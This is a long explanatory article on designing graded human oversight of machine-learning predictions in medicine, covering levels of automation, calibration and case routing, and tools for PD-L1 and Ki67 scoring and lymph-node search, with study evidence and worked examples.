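# Graded human oversight of machine-learning predictions in medicine: from accept-or-reject to stepwise correction

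## Background: accept-or-reject decisions and levels of automation

Graded human oversight is a way of designing medical prediction tools so that clinicians can check and correct the output by degrees. A prediction here is the label, score, percentage or measurement that a trained machine-learning model produces for one patient, image or record. With many tools, the clinician can only accept the prediction or discard it and do the work by hand. Graded designs add intermediate levels of human checking, called tiers, each suited to a certain range of prediction quality.

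Suppose a model measures tumours on CT scans, which are stacks of X-ray slices through the body. For one patient it outputs a volume of 14 millilitres, and the radiologist sees only that number and can either accept or reject it. Accepting takes a second, while rejecting means outlining the tumour by hand on every slice where it appears, which might take ten minutes. The number matters because growth since the last scan could lead to a change of treatment, but the radiologist can't tell from the number alone whether it is right. To check it, she has to outline the tumour herself, and then she has her own measurement and hardly needs the model's. She may still value the model's number as a second opinion, but it has saved her no work.

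Let *m* be the time the manual task takes, *c* the time it takes to check whether a prediction is good enough, and *p* the share of predictions that pass. A clinician who checks every case and redoes the failures spends an average of *c* + (1 − *p*)*m* per case. This saves time only if *c* is less than *pm*. With a ten-minute task, a two-minute check and 80% of predictions passing, the average is four minutes. But if the only way to check a prediction is to do the task manually, every case takes ten minutes, however accurate the model becomes.

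Now suppose the interface draws the model's outline on the scan, and the radiologist can adjust it on single slices. Of the 20% of predictions that fail, perhaps three quarters need only a three-minute repair. The average time drops to just under three minutes (2 + 0.15 × 3 + 0.05 × 10). These figures are invented, but they illustrate how a graded design could save time, through quicker checks and through repairs to predictions that are nearly right. Lindvall and Molin, two designers of pathology software, call the two-button interface a verification cliff and their graded alternative a verification staircase.

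Clinicians can accept a prediction without checking it. In *Bridging perspectives*, an interview study with health professionals and AI experts, one AI expert said that measuring tumours is so slow that radiologists would want the tool to do all of it. This is a secondhand account of what radiologists want, and a health professional in the same study took the opposite view, saying that clinicians cannot let the machine decide when they cannot follow its logic.

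The same difficulty arises in law. In *When Doctors and AI Interact*, Verdicchio and Perin (2022) discuss a doctor who misses a cancer because an imaging system failed to flag it. They propose that doctors may normally rely on such a system but have a duty to contradict it when concrete signs point to an error. They concede that a doctor has to examine the system's conclusion to notice those signs. Time is not always the only obstacle, since users without expertise in a task may be unable to judge whether a model's advice is acceptable at all (Chignell, Chung and colleagues, 2024, *The Model Mastery Lifecycle*).

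### Levels of automation

The idea of sharing a task between a human and a machine is much older than medical machine learning. Engineers had long assigned each task entirely to one or the other, according to *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999). In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) considered remotely controlled underwater vehicles, which could not be made fully autonomous. They proposed levels of automation, which describe how much of a task the machine does and how much is left to the human, to get some of the benefit of automation without a fully autonomous machine.

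Their table ran to three pages. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011), in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, reproduce the condensed version that later writers generally use. In paraphrase, its ten levels are:

1. The human does everything, with no help from the computer.
2. The computer lays out all the options.
3. The computer narrows the options to a few.
4. The computer suggests one option.
5. The computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves.
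6. The computer carries out its suggestion unless the human vetoes it within a limited time.
7. The computer acts, then always informs the human.
8. The computer acts, and informs the human only on request.
9. The computer acts, and its own rules settle whether it informs the human.
10. The computer acts and ignores the human.

An accept-or-reject tool sits at level 4 or 5. The condensed list includes the human's approval but doesn't cover what happens when the human withholds it, which is where graded designs differ. This is partly because the original table's title limited the levels to "a single elemental decisive step". Johnson and colleagues complain that later researchers stretched the scale from single steps to whole activities. They add that almost any machine counts as fully autonomous if its task is defined narrowly enough. The tumour measurement shows why the size of the step matters.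 The volume is one step when the radiologist has only two buttons, but an editable outline divides it into perhaps thirty, one per slice, so the radiologist can redo two and leave the other twenty-eight to the machine.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, refined the scheme by applying the levels separately to four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A system can then be highly automated in one function and much less so in another. The tumour tool automates the analysis almost completely, finding the tumour and computing its volume, but doctors still choose the treatment. On a single scale, the tool would look like modest decision support, even though the doctors' decision relies on an analysis they have no practical way to inspect.

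Johnson and colleagues find even this refinement inadequate because it still leaves out how the human's work and the machine's depend on each other. They also doubt that the levels form a real order. A computer that shows a filtered list of options seems to have less autonomy than one that picks an option, but it may have more power if the human has no other way to learn what the options were. Jamieson and Skraaning worry that models of this kind may not describe how operators behave in complex real systems, so their predictions may not match observations.

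Some of these critics expect more of the levels than their inventors did. According to a later textbook, *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, Sheridan and Verplank wanted to counter the popular notion that a system is either automated or not, and never intended the levels to guide design. For medical tools, the 1978 scale still works well to show that automation is a matter of degree, but it doesn't help a designer decide which tiers to build.

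### Medical versions

Bitterman and colleagues took the levels of automation that engineers use for self-driving cars and adapted them for medicine. Verdicchio and Perin list the five medical levels as data presentation, clinical decision support, conditional automation, high automation and full automation. *Defining autonomy in medical AI*, a summary from a Harvard research programme, describes the model as risk-based and intended to inform regulation and clinical evaluation.

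A level of automation borrowed from driving can require far more of the human in a clinic than in a car. Chignell and colleagues explain that in driving, conditional automation means the driver must be ready to take over on request, and high automation means the vehicle does all the driving, though it may allow an override. A driver who takes over can look at the road, but a radiologist who takes over from an accept-or-reject tool has to start the reading from the beginning.

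Verdicchio and Perin have a different objection: the autonomy of a medical system is very hard to define because many people shape what the system does. In a deep-learning classifier (a network that adjusts its own parameters during training), doctors supply the diagnoses that the network learns to match, and developers decide what rate of mismatch is low enough to stop training. They raise this objection against the tempting legal inference that responsibility should shift from doctor to designer as the level of automation rises. The objection is strong against that inference but weaker against using levels simply to describe who does what with a given case. Even there, it is a useful reminder that somebody chose an acceptable error rate for every "automatic" decision.

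Other medical schemes cut the range differently, and according to their purpose:

- American billing codes, as *Developing current procedural terminology codes that describe the work performed by machines* explains, divide services into assistive, augmentative and autonomous by the work the machine does for the physician. An assistive service detects relevant data and does not reduce the physician's work.
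- *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR’s right*, a legal analysis of European data-protection law, separates assisting systems from partially and fully automated ones. A partially automated system takes the medical decision itself but requests human input in certain instances.
- *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* has an advisory level at which the clinician "approves or rejects AI outputs", so the two-button choice is part of the definition.

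A single label can also leave out much about a system's autonomy. *Toward Autonomous Clinics*, on robots in clinical care, recommends reporting autonomy along four dimensions: what the robot can do, what the AI can recommend, how far the workflow runs without human input, and who has authority over it. Designers can't use any of these schemes to decide which patients' predictions to review more closely. For that, they need a measure of how good each prediction is likely to be.

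### Confidence, calibration, coverage and per-case accuracy

Many models attach a confidence score to each prediction, a number that indicates how likely the prediction is to be right. Calibration is the match between those scores and reality: of all predictions with 90% confidence, about 90% should be correct. Suppose a well-calibrated model labels 200 scans as showing a tumour or not, with these (invented) results:

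| Confidence score | Scans | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 100 | 95 | 5 |
| 80% | 60 | 48 | 12 |
| 60% | 40 | 24 | 16 |

The model is right on 167 of 200 scans, or 83.5%. If a hospital lets the system handle every scan with a score of at least 90% and sends the rest to a radiologist, the system handles 100 of the 200, a coverage of 50%. Five wrong labels go through without review, and the radiologist has a chance to catch the other 28. Lowering the threshold to 75% raises coverage to 80% and lets 17 wrong labels through. Choosing a threshold is a trade-off between human work and unreviewed errors, and calibration allows the hospital to estimate this trade-off in advance. If only 85 of the 100 highest-scoring labels were correct, the 90% threshold would give the same coverage and the same scores, but 15 unreviewed errors instead of five.

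Good calibration is not sufficient. A model that gave all 200 scans a score of 83.5% would be perfectly calibrated on this set and useless for sorting them. The scores also have to separate likely successes from likely failures, a property that statisticians call discrimination. A hospital can measure both before anyone acts on the predictions, through what Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems*, call silent deployment: the model runs on current patients, the hospital logs its outputs without showing them to clinicians, and evaluators later compare them with what turned out to be true. (The phrase "trust calibration" means something else. Wong, Han and colleagues (2025), in *From Trust in Automation to Trust in AI in Healthcare*, use it for the match between how far people trust a system and how far it deserves trust.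 Clinicians can over-trust a model whose scores are perfectly calibrated.)

These are all properties of groups of cases. A clinician with one patient wants to know the per-case accuracy, meaning how well the model has done on this case. A single label is either right or wrong. Five of the hundred scans in the top row of the table have wrong labels, and their scores are identical to those of the other ninety-five. A prediction with many parts can be partly right, and a model that outlines tumours well on average may do almost perfectly on one scan and badly on the next, for example because the tumour borders on tissue of similar brightness.

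Nobody can tell how accurate a prediction is for a particular case at the time of use, because the correct answer isn't yet known. Every tiered design therefore has to rely on a substitute, such as the model's confidence score, a score for the patient's risk of disease, or the clinician's impression after a quick look at the evidence. Confidence scores may be badly calibrated on a new hospital's patients. Risk scores measure the chance of disease, not the chance that the prediction is wrong. A clinician's quick look is open to automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even against other evidence.

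### Who chooses the tier

Tiered designs differ in who can change the level of automation. In research on adaptive automation, where the division of work changes during use, this power is called invocation authority. According to *The Effects of Levels of Invocation Authority on Adaptive Automation*, it can belong to the human operator, the computer, or both through mutual suggestions and approvals.

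In some medical designs, the clinician chooses the level of automation and can change it within a case. After looking at the prediction, she might accept most of an outline, correct two slices, or discard the outline and start again. In other designs, known as case routing, the system sorts whole cases into tiers before any clinician has seen them, usually by comparing a score with a threshold. The hospital's 90% rule in the example above is a simple form of case routing, and so is the partially automated system in the legal analysis.

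Human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop use differ in when a person steps in. In human-in-the-loop use, as Poursoltan and colleagues define it, a person reviews the output and decides whether and how to use it. In human-on-the-loop use, the system starts an action without prior review, and staff oversee it afterwards by checking flagged or selected cases. User-chosen levels are normally human-in-the-loop, but routing can be either. A router might release some results without prior review, or it might only determine whether one or two specialists read each scan.

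The two kinds of design need different evidence. Where clinicians choose the level, a study has to show that they stop checking when the prediction is good and go further when it is not. Time saved and a low number of corrections are not enough to show this. Poursoltan and colleagues warn that minimal editing may reflect either an accurate model or insufficient scrutiny. Human corrections can also be wrong. Poursoltan and colleagues cite a study of AI systems that extracted hospital quality measures from records, in which nearly half of the disagreements with human abstractors came from human error. Someone has to adjudicate the disagreements before the edits can be used to judge the model.

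When a system decides which cases get full review, its evaluation must give more weight to the cases it keeps from that review. For human-on-the-loop prediction, Poursoltan and colleagues stress checking whether the system escalates the right cases and whether staff can still detect and correct an error when they review it later. Some models can abstain when their training data do not represent a case well enough, but an abstention rule also needs testing on the cases where the model did not abstain. If clinicians in a trial open every case and quickly correct the predictions, the trial provides no evidence about errors in cases that a router would have withheld from them. A low error rate among routed cases also does not show that clinicians would pick the right level of automation if the choice were theirs.

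## Scoring PD-L1 in tumour tissue: the verification staircase

Some tumour cells carry a protein called PD-L1 on their surface, which helps protect them from the immune system. Certain expensive drugs can remove this protection, but they are unlikely to help a patient whose tumour doesn't rely on it. To check for this, a laboratory stains a thin slice of the tumour, which turns the membranes of cells with PD-L1 brown, and a pathologist estimates what share of the tumour cells have a stained membrane. *Verification Staircase* (Lindvall and Molin, 2020) describes a protocol with two cut-offs. Below 1%, the treatment will probably not work and doctors should not offer it. Above 1% it might work, and above 50% doctors can expect it to be effective.

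Pathologists can estimate the share of tumour cells with a stained membrane at a glance, but this is error-prone. Counting the stained and unstained tumour cells is more accurate but takes orders of magnitude longer. Some pathologists compromise by counting only within a small area that seems representative. Immune cells such as macrophages can also carry PD-L1, as Plass, Olteanu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Comparative performance of PD‐L1 scoring by pathologists and AI algorithms*, so brown colour alone isn't enough to decide whether a cell counts.

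Even trained pathologists disagree on PD-L1 scores. *Training on PD-L1 scoring in non-small cell lung cancer* (2026) reports on 751 pathologists who took a course in 2016 and 2017, using slides with many cases near the cut-offs. Agreement between readers was 95.6% on whether a case reached the 1% cut-off and 87.3% on whether it reached 50%. The six pathologists in the study by Plass and colleagues agreed less on the category below 1% than on the category from 50% up, with Fleiss' kappa values of 0.56 and 0.87 (kappa corrects for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect). The two studies used different slides and measures, so they don't show which cut-off is harder to judge.

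A model can apply the slow method to a large area. Lindvall and Molin labelled a set of cases by hand and trained a neural network to classify tissue at the level of cells, so the percentage can be calculated from two counts. In the simplest interface, the pathologist outlines an area and receives a figure such as 3%. This is a verification cliff, because the only check better than a glance at the slide is to count the cells. Lindvall and Molin expect that users will always reject the figure unless they have very strong guarantees that the model works on every possible case, but give no data for this.

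### How accuracy varies from case to case

The percentage for one patient comes from labels on many cells, so developers who have labelled the same case by hand can measure how well the model did on that patient alone. Lindvall and Molin use the F1 score for this. Take stained tumour cells as the target, and let TP be the number that the model finds, FP the number of other cells that it wrongly labels as stained tumour cells, and FN the number that it misses. Then

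F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN).

The F1 score runs from 0 to 1. It is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the model's positive labels that are right) and recall (the share of the real positives the model finds). Suppose a sample contains 100 stained tumour cells and the model labels 90 cells as stained, 80 of them correctly. There are 10 false positives and 20 false negatives, so F1 is 160/190, or 0.84.

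Across many patients, the scores typically form a peak near the model's average, with a long tail of worse cases that includes some almost complete failures. Lindvall and Molin report this shape from many of their own applications. Their chart has no numbers on its vertical axis, though, so it doesn't show how many patients are in the tail. They suggest building a different tool for each stretch of the distribution, for example:

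- For F1 between 0.9 and 1.0, a clear display of the result that the user can verify quickly.
- For F1 between 0.7 and 0.9, a tool for small corrections that also updates the overall result.
- For F1 between 0.4 and 0.7, a semi-automatic aid that doesn't use the original predictions at all.

Below that, the pathologist would do the task manually. The bands are meant to help designers plan. The software can't use them to pick a tool for a new patient because the model's F1 score for that patient is unknown, so Lindvall and Molin leave the choice to the pathologist.

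F1 is also an imperfect guide to how much checking a case needs. Suppose two samples each contain 1,000 tumour cells. In the first, 100 cells are stained, and the model misses 20 of them but wrongly labels 20 others as stained. The errors cancel, so the model reports the correct share, 10%. In the second, only eight cells are stained. The model finds all eight but wrongly labels four others as stained, so it reports 1.2% instead of 0.8% and puts the patient on the wrong side of the cut-off. F1 is 0.8 in both cases. For a treatment decision, the distance between the stained share and the cut-off matters at least as much as the accuracy of the labels.

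### Checking patches one at a time

Lindvall and Molin first built a single level between the percentage and manual review, meant for cases where most cells have the right label and a few need correction. The software lays a regular grid over the tissue and takes a small image, or patch, at each grid point. A gallery groups the patches by the model's labels. The pathologist can click on a patch to see it at full magnification, and reclassify it with a button or by dragging it to another group. The overall percentage then changes at once. Because the grid covers only a subset of the cells, the percentage always appears with a confidence interval, for example 31.4% [30.0–32.8].

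They had considered a heatmap that would colour every point of the tissue by the model's decision. A heatmap gives a quick impression, but nobody could check and correct a decision for every pixel. With the grid, the percentage is based on a limited number of decisions that a person could in principle review.

When the interval came too close to a cut-off, the pathologist could add patches by making the grid denser. This worked for the large group of patients whose results were far from any cut-off. For others, the grid became so dense that the checking overwhelmed the pathologists, and they went back to the manual method. They had usually checked many patches by then, so in these cases the tool added to their work.

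The failure follows from the arithmetic of sampling. If a share *p* of *n* sampled tumour cells is stained, the simplest 95% interval for the true share is

*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

To separate the result from a cut-off at distance *d*, the half-width of the interval must be no larger than *d*, which requires

*n* ≥ 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*)/*d*².

For a share of 3% and a cut-off of 1%, *d* is 0.02 and *n* comes to 3.84 × 0.0291/0.0004, or about 280. The same calculation gives very different numbers for other cases:

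| Share of stained cells | Cut-off | Patches needed (about) |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1% | 280 |
| 1.5% | 1% | 2,270 |
| 1.2% | 1% | 11,400 |
| 60% | 50% | 90 |
| 52% | 50% | 2,400 |

Halving the distance to the cut-off roughly quadruples the number of patches needed. *Artificial intelligence-assisted interpretation of Ki-67 expression and repeatability in breast cancer* (2022) gives 500 to 1,000 tumour cells as the minimum for an acceptable manual count of Ki-67, another stain. That many cells is plenty for a tumour at 3%, but not for one at 1.5%.

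The numbers in the table are on the low side because they are calculated as if the sample showed exactly the true share. With 280 patches from a tumour at 3%, the expected number of stained cells is about eight, and roughly half of samples will have fewer and leave the 1% cut-off inside the interval. The simple formula is also only a rough approximation when the expected count is that small. The calculation also includes only patches that show tumour cells, whereas a grid over real tissue will include some that don't.

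The prototype's intervals may not follow this formula. One screen shows 72.6% [69–76] with N=3601, while the formula would give about 71.1–74.1. Lindvall and Molin don't explain how they calculate the interval. N may include patches without tumour cells, in which case the percentage would be based on a smaller sample.

### Errors that a larger sample can't remove

A confidence interval of this kind covers only the error from sampling cells and assumes that every label is correct. Suppose that 0.5% of a patient's tumour cells are stained, and that the model also labels 1% of the unstained cells as stained. Its estimate will be about 1.5%. With 10,000 patches, the interval runs from about 1.3% to 1.7%, which excludes both the cut-off and the true value. A denser grid would narrow the interval but leave it centred on the wrong value. The pathologist can discover the problem only by looking at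 the patches.

Commercial PD-L1 software makes systematic errors. Plass and colleagues tested two programs, Roche's uPath and an application from Visiopharm, and concluded that both may have difficulty distinguishing living tumour cells from dead ones and from macrophages. In one case, the pathologists scored 75%, uPath 45% and Visiopharm 60%, so uPath would have put the patient below the 50% cut-off. According to the caption, uPath wrongly counted macrophages and dead cells as stained tumour cells. That error alone would raise the percentage, so the program must also have missed stained cells or counted too many unstained ones. Someone who saw only the 45% score could not have known that it resulted from errors in both directions.

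### Correcting groups of similar patches

Lindvall and Molin found that most of their model's errors were somewhat systematic, with the same wrong label on many patches that looked alike. For instance, the shade of brown that should count as stained may differ from one patient's slide to the next, and a model that applies the same cutoff to every slide will then mislabel a whole class of cells on some of them. Because such errors are convenient to correct together, Lindvall and Molin added an algorithm that clusters the patches within each predicted label by visual similarity, so the pathologist can relabel a whole cluster in one action. This method, called batch correction, is also used in tools for labelling text.

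When labels are corrected by cluster, a case with a low F1 score can be easier to repair than one with a higher score, a difference the accuracy bands don't capture. A few batch corrections might fix nearly all of 400 wrong labels if they come from a single misjudged shade of brown, while 60 unrelated errors need 60 separate corrections.

The finished prototype offers four levels: the overall percentage, batch correction of clusters, individual correction of patches, and manual review. It doesn't include the aid that Lindvall and Molin suggested for the 0.4–0.7 band, since the clusters still start from the model's labels. They describe a typical session roughly as follows:

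1. The pathologist opens the case and starts the tool.
2. She compares the overall percentage with the look of the tissue. If it seems reasonable and the interval is far from a cut-off, she accepts it.
3. Otherwise, if the grid is sparse, she goes through the patches in the top clusters and corrects them one by one. She watches the percentage and interval change, and stops when she is making fewer corrections per cluster.
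4. If the grid is dense, with more than 500 patches, she judges each of the top clusters by its first patch and relabels the whole cluster if that patch is wrong.
5. She looks for patches that don't belong in their cluster and drags them to the right category, where the software assigns them to another cluster.
6. After a few clusters with no errors or very few, she stops and treats the rest as probably correct.

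Most of the time saved comes from the last step, which depends on the order of the list. The software puts the clusters that the model is least certain about first, and orders the patches within each cluster the same way. If the model's errors are mostly among its uncertain labels, a pathologist who finds none near the top can reasonably stop. But if the model confidently labels macrophages as tumour cells, those patches will be far down the list and she will stop before reaching them. This stopping rule therefore works only if the model's confidence scores separate right labels from wrong ones on the slide being checked, and Lindvall and Molin report no test of that.

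Batch correction can also turn one misreading into many wrong labels. In a sample where 34 of 2,270 tumour-cell patches are stained, the share is 1.5%. If the pathologist mistakes the first patch in a cluster of twelve stained patches for unstained and relabels the whole cluster, the share falls to 0.97% and the patient loses eligibility. Step 5 offers some protection, provided she examines the other eleven patches.

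Walker, Talawalla and colleagues (2024), in *PatchSorter*, measured how group labelling affects speed and accuracy, although for research images and not for diagnosis. Their software places similar patches close together on a two-dimensional map. A pathologist circles a region, looks at the patches in it and labels them all with a keystroke. In four tasks with more than 120,000 objects in total, pathologists worked 2.9 to 7.2 times as fast as with a tool that showed one patch at a time, excluding the time the computer spent on training. The labels from the two methods agreed for 86% to 97% of the objects compared.

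Telling lymphocytes (a type of immune cell) from other cells in breast cancer produced both the largest gain in speed and the lowest agreement. The pathologist went from 0.43 labels per second to 3.1. At those speeds, the 2,270 patches in the sampling example would take about 88 minutes one at a time and 12 minutes in groups. The 12-minute figure is probably optimistic for a single patient, because PatchSorter reached that average speed over about 100,000 cells while it was learning from the pathologist's labels. But checking existing labels may be faster than supplying new ones.

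The 86% agreement would be worrying near a 1% cut-off, where a few labels can decide the result. Only one pathologist did each task, using both methods, and some cells are ambiguous, so part of the disagreement may be the pathologist's own inconsistency. Walker and colleagues also found that group labelling worked best for obvious cases. Objects on the border between two classes still needed slow, careful work, and one task, on scarring in the kidney's filtering units, needed it throughout.

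### Why the levels have to fit together

With separate tools for good, middling and bad predictions, the pathologist would have to choose which to use. Lindvall and Molin think she can learn to choose if the levels are connected, correctable and composable, and if the display makes errors easy to see. If the levels are connected, correcting one patch immediately updates the percentage. If they are correctable, she can fix the errors she finds, whereas a two-button interface only lets her reject the prediction. If they are composable, the percentage is calculated from the same patches she can inspect, so correcting the patches corrects the result, which a heatmap wouldn't allow.

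A pathologist could learn to judge from the look of a slide how accurate the model is likely to be on it, without any explanation of the model's inner workings. For example, she might open a slide with faint staining and see a percentage that looks a little low. She steps down to the clusters, finds that the model has labelled many faintly brown cells as unstained, and corrects them, which raises the percentage from 38% to 55%. She finds the same error on another faint slide, and after a while she goes straight to the clusters when the staining is faint and accepts the percentage more readily when it is strong. If the levels were not connected, she could correct the same cells without learning how much they affected the percentage.

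This depends on the model making recognisable errors and continuing to make the same ones. Lindvall and Molin tried versions in which the model retrained on the pathologist's corrections and updated its other predictions. They left this out because users lost control when a correction in one place could change results elsewhere, and they had not found a satisfactory way to handle that in a safety-critical task. In the prototype, a correction affects only the patches and clusters involved and the overall ratio. Walker and colleagues instead let the model learn during the session. This generally made labelling faster, but in a task with kidney tubules the classes became harder to separate for a time, partly because the pathologist had changed some of the early labels. That is tolerable when the goal is a large set of training labels, but would be harder to accept during a diagnosis.

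Some of these ideas go back to Molin's earlier work. In *Understanding Design for Automated Image Analysis in Digital Pathology*, Molin, Wozniak and colleagues (2016) analysed meeting minutes, design briefs, interviews and personal notes from their own projects. They identified four considerations for bringing image analysis into routine use: level of detail, verification, communication and transparency. The staircase can be read as an attempt to handle the first two together, since the pathologist verifies a result by changing the level of detail. Molin's doctoral thesis, *Diagnostic Review with Digital Pathology* (2016), gives the underlying reason for caution, that automatic algorithms cannot deal with unforeseen cases.

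### Designing for the model at hand

A developer might prefer to improve the model until corrections become unnecessary. Lindvall and Molin (2020), in *Designing for the Long Tail of Machine Learning*, explain why this gets expensive. A model's error tends to fall with the amount of training data according to an inverse power law, so each further improvement needs a multiple of the data that the previous one needed. Suppose that going from 1,000 to 10,000 labelled examples halves the error from 20% to 10%. On the same curve, reaching 5% takes 100,000 examples and reaching 2.5% takes a million. (These figures are invented. The real curve depends on the model, the difficulty of the problem and the quality of the labels.)

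They divide the curve into two phases. In the bootstrap phase, a small amount of data improves the model quickly, and it makes sense to pay experts to label examples. In the long-tail phase, progress requires so much data that the system has to collect it from users during their normal work. In the staircase proposal, "long tail" instead means a group of patients for whom the model does badly.

A correction tool allows developers to release a model before it is very good, and the corrections can then serve as training data for the next version. But they would be an unusual sample, because pathologists in the staircase mostly look at the clusters where the model's predictions are least certain, while the learning curve is based on the assumption that examples are drawn at random from the whole population. Lindvall and Molin note that examples chosen by users can be more informative than random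 ones, but they know of nobody who has established what effect this has on large data sets. Developers would also need to distinguish labels that a pathologist checked and left unchanged from labels that she never saw.

### What three pathologists made of it

Lindvall and Molin showed the version with clusters to three pathologists who had not taken part in the design and had never used the tool. They wanted to know whether it could be clinically useful and whether pathologists seemed able to learn strategies that balance control, time and diagnostic quality. Their assessment was qualitative. They report no measurements of accuracy or time and call the results mostly anecdotal.

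The pathologists tended to go down to the level of cells at first. They said they would need "alone time" with the tool to learn what systematic errors the model makes and how those errors relate to the way a case looks. They were tentatively positive about whether they could learn when to work at which level, but said they would only know with time.

In 2020 there was little evidence for the central claim, that clinicians will learn to match the level of checking to the quality of the prediction. Careful people using an unfamiliar tool can be expected to want to inspect single cells. With experience they could do so less, or they could continue and lose the time that the upper levels should save. They could also stop looking below the percentage. A first session can't show which of these will happen. A better test would follow pathologists over weeks, with slides from both the peak and the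 tail of the accuracy distribution.

### Evidence from other scoring tools

The evidence for having a correction step is stronger than the evidence for this particular set of levels. *Clinical relevance of AI-based PD-L1 scoring in non-small cell lung cancer* (Maniewski, Borowczak et al., 2026) compared uPath with one experienced pathologist on 333 lung cancers. The two put 20 patients (6%) in different categories. Sixteen of these disagreements were at the 1% cut-off, and in eleven of those uPath scored the patient below 1% and the pathologist scored them above it. One never chose the lowest category when the other chose the highest. On these figures, most patients would need only a quick check, and a small group near the cut-offs would need a closer one.

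Plass and colleagues got a much worse result from the same program. On 51 lung cancers, they compared uPath with the median score of six pathologists at the 50% cut-off, the only one for which the program has European certification. Kappa was 0.35, against 0.67 for the Visiopharm program. When they compared each pathologist with the other five, the lowest kappa was 0.79. Maniewski and colleagues, who used a single reader as the reference, found 98.8% agreement at this cut-off. The two laboratories also used different scanners, but neither study tested what caused the gap. A hospital can't assume that a program's accuracy elsewhere will hold on its own slides, which is a good reason to let pathologists inspect and correct the labels.

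At the hospital where Maniewski and colleagues work, pathologists already routinely start PD-L1 scoring from the AI score, which they review on the slide and can adjust. But the study compared the program with a pathologist working independently, so it doesn't show how often pathologists adjust scores in practice or whether they adjust the right ones.

The evidence on corrections is more direct for Ki67, a protein that marks dividing cells and helps doctors judge how aggressive a breast cancer is. As with PD-L1, the score is the percentage of tumour cells that are stained. Most Swedish laboratories already use AI to help with Ki67 scoring, according to *A bottom-up initiated digital external quality assessment scheme for the state-of-the-art pathology* (2025). In *The human-in-the-loop*, Bodén and colleagues (2021) looked back at tissue areas that pathologists had scored with image-analysis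 software, correcting its results where they saw fit. The spread of the errors, measured as a standard deviation, was 14.9 percentage points for estimates by eye, 7.2 for the software alone and 6.9 for the software with human corrections.

On average, the corrections made no discernible difference, but they helped in individual cases where the software had failed badly because the staining was faint or because it had confused the tumour with the surrounding tissue. Bodén and colleagues conclude that human correction is mainly useful for repairing major failures, not for fine-tuning results that are already close. Such repairs may have been rare. By a rough calculation, fully correcting a single error of about 20 points in a set of 100 cases would lower the standard deviation from 7.2 to 6.9 if nothing else changed.

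This fits the idea of a long tail and supports giving pathologists a way to repair the worst cases. It gives less support to the level of small individual corrections, where a pathologist could spend a long time moving patches without improving the score, unless the patient is near a cut-off. The choice of level also becomes more important, because if only a few patients in a hundred benefit from correction, the design helps only when pathologists can recognise those few.

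Human correction of a mitosis counter, which finds dividing cells by their shape, provides weak evidence in the same direction. In *Breast cancer survival prediction using an automated mitosis detection pipeline* (2024), an experienced pathologist reclassified the objects that a model had found in 30 tumours. The software then used his corrections to reselect the area for counting, much as a connected level would, and he reviewed the result. The correlation with the score in the original pathology report rose from 0.40 to 0.51. With only 30 cases, this difference could easily be chance, and the original reports are an imperfect standard.

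A larger study, *AI improves accuracy, agreement and efficiency of pathologists for Ki67 assessments* (2024), had 90 pathologists score ten breast cancer samples with and without AI help. The help reduced their average error from 5.9% to 2.1% and their median scoring time by 11.9%. This comparison doesn't separate what the pathologists contributed from what the software would have achieved alone. In the Ki67 study by Bodén and colleagues, nearly all of the improvement over estimates by eye came from the software.

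Better agreement between readers is even harder to interpret. *A Thorough Review of the Clinical Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists a study of 802 lung-cancer slides in which AI assistance improved pathologists' consensus on PD-L1. In *AI-Assisted Scoring Improves Interobserver Agreement in Breast Cancer Biomarker Evaluation* (2026), agreement on Ki67 rose from 0.74 to 1.00 between pathologists and from 0.78 to 0.99 between medical students, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Readers who each checked the cells and made their own corrections would probably still differ a little. If they all accepted the software's number instead, they would agree perfectly even if it were wrong.

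## Searching tissue slides: tools that show the evidence behind a summary

When pathologists score PD-L1, the cells they have to judge are in plain view. Many other pathology tasks are mainly searches, where the diagnosis may depend on a few cells somewhere on a large slide. The tumour scans used in *Augmenting Pathologists with NaviPath* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) averaged 7.15 billion pixels, and showing one at full size would take about 860 4K computer screens.

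A model can search the whole slide and mark the places that look suspicious. The pathologist can see and dismiss a mark on harmless tissue, but a missed tumour leaves nothing on the screen to correct. It is also harder to catch than a mislabelled cell in the verification staircase, because the cell is still somewhere in the gallery, while the tumour may be in tissue that the pathologist never looks at.

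### Showing suspicious regions first

After surgeons remove a colon tumour, a pathologist checks the nearby lymph nodes for tumour cells. If the nodes contain any, the cancer may have spread, and doctors offer the patient further treatment. According to Linköping University, where Martin Lindvall did his doctoral research, his team chose this task because pathologists described it as relatively easy but tedious. Pathologists are also very fast at it, so a tool whose results take long to check would save them no time.

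The tool, Rapid Assisted Visual Search, first shows an overview of the tissue and then several areas of suspected cancer. The pathologist can ignore these suggestions at any point and examine all the tissue as usual. Gu and colleagues note that she can also adjust the sensitivity, which changes how much the software marks. If she sees no cancer in the marked areas, the sample counts as cancer-free.

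*Rapid Assisted Visual Search* (Lindvall and Lundström, 2021) reports that the tool reduced the time needed while maintaining quality in an evaluation with six pathologists. Most users at first looked at the suggestions but ignored them, then used them more as they gained confidence. This doesn't show that they relied on the tool in the right cases. The three pathologists who tried the PD-L1 prototype could only speculate about this kind of learning.

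Suppose a node contains a tumour, but only outside the marked areas. A pathologist who follows the normal procedure will call the sample cancer-free. She could examine the whole slide, but she has no particular reason to, because in a healthy node the tool also marks a few areas, all harmless.

A pathologist may not learn about the tool's misses from experience either. In an invented example, 300 of 1,000 patients have a tumour in a lymph node, and a model marks the tumour in 294 of them. The pathologist will find nothing in the marked areas of the other 706 patients, six of whom have cancer. If she re-examined 50 of the 706 in full, she would probably find no misses and would trust the tool more. It is much easier to show that the tool saves time than to show with 95% confidence that its miss rate is below 1%, which takes about 300 patients with tumours and not a single miss.

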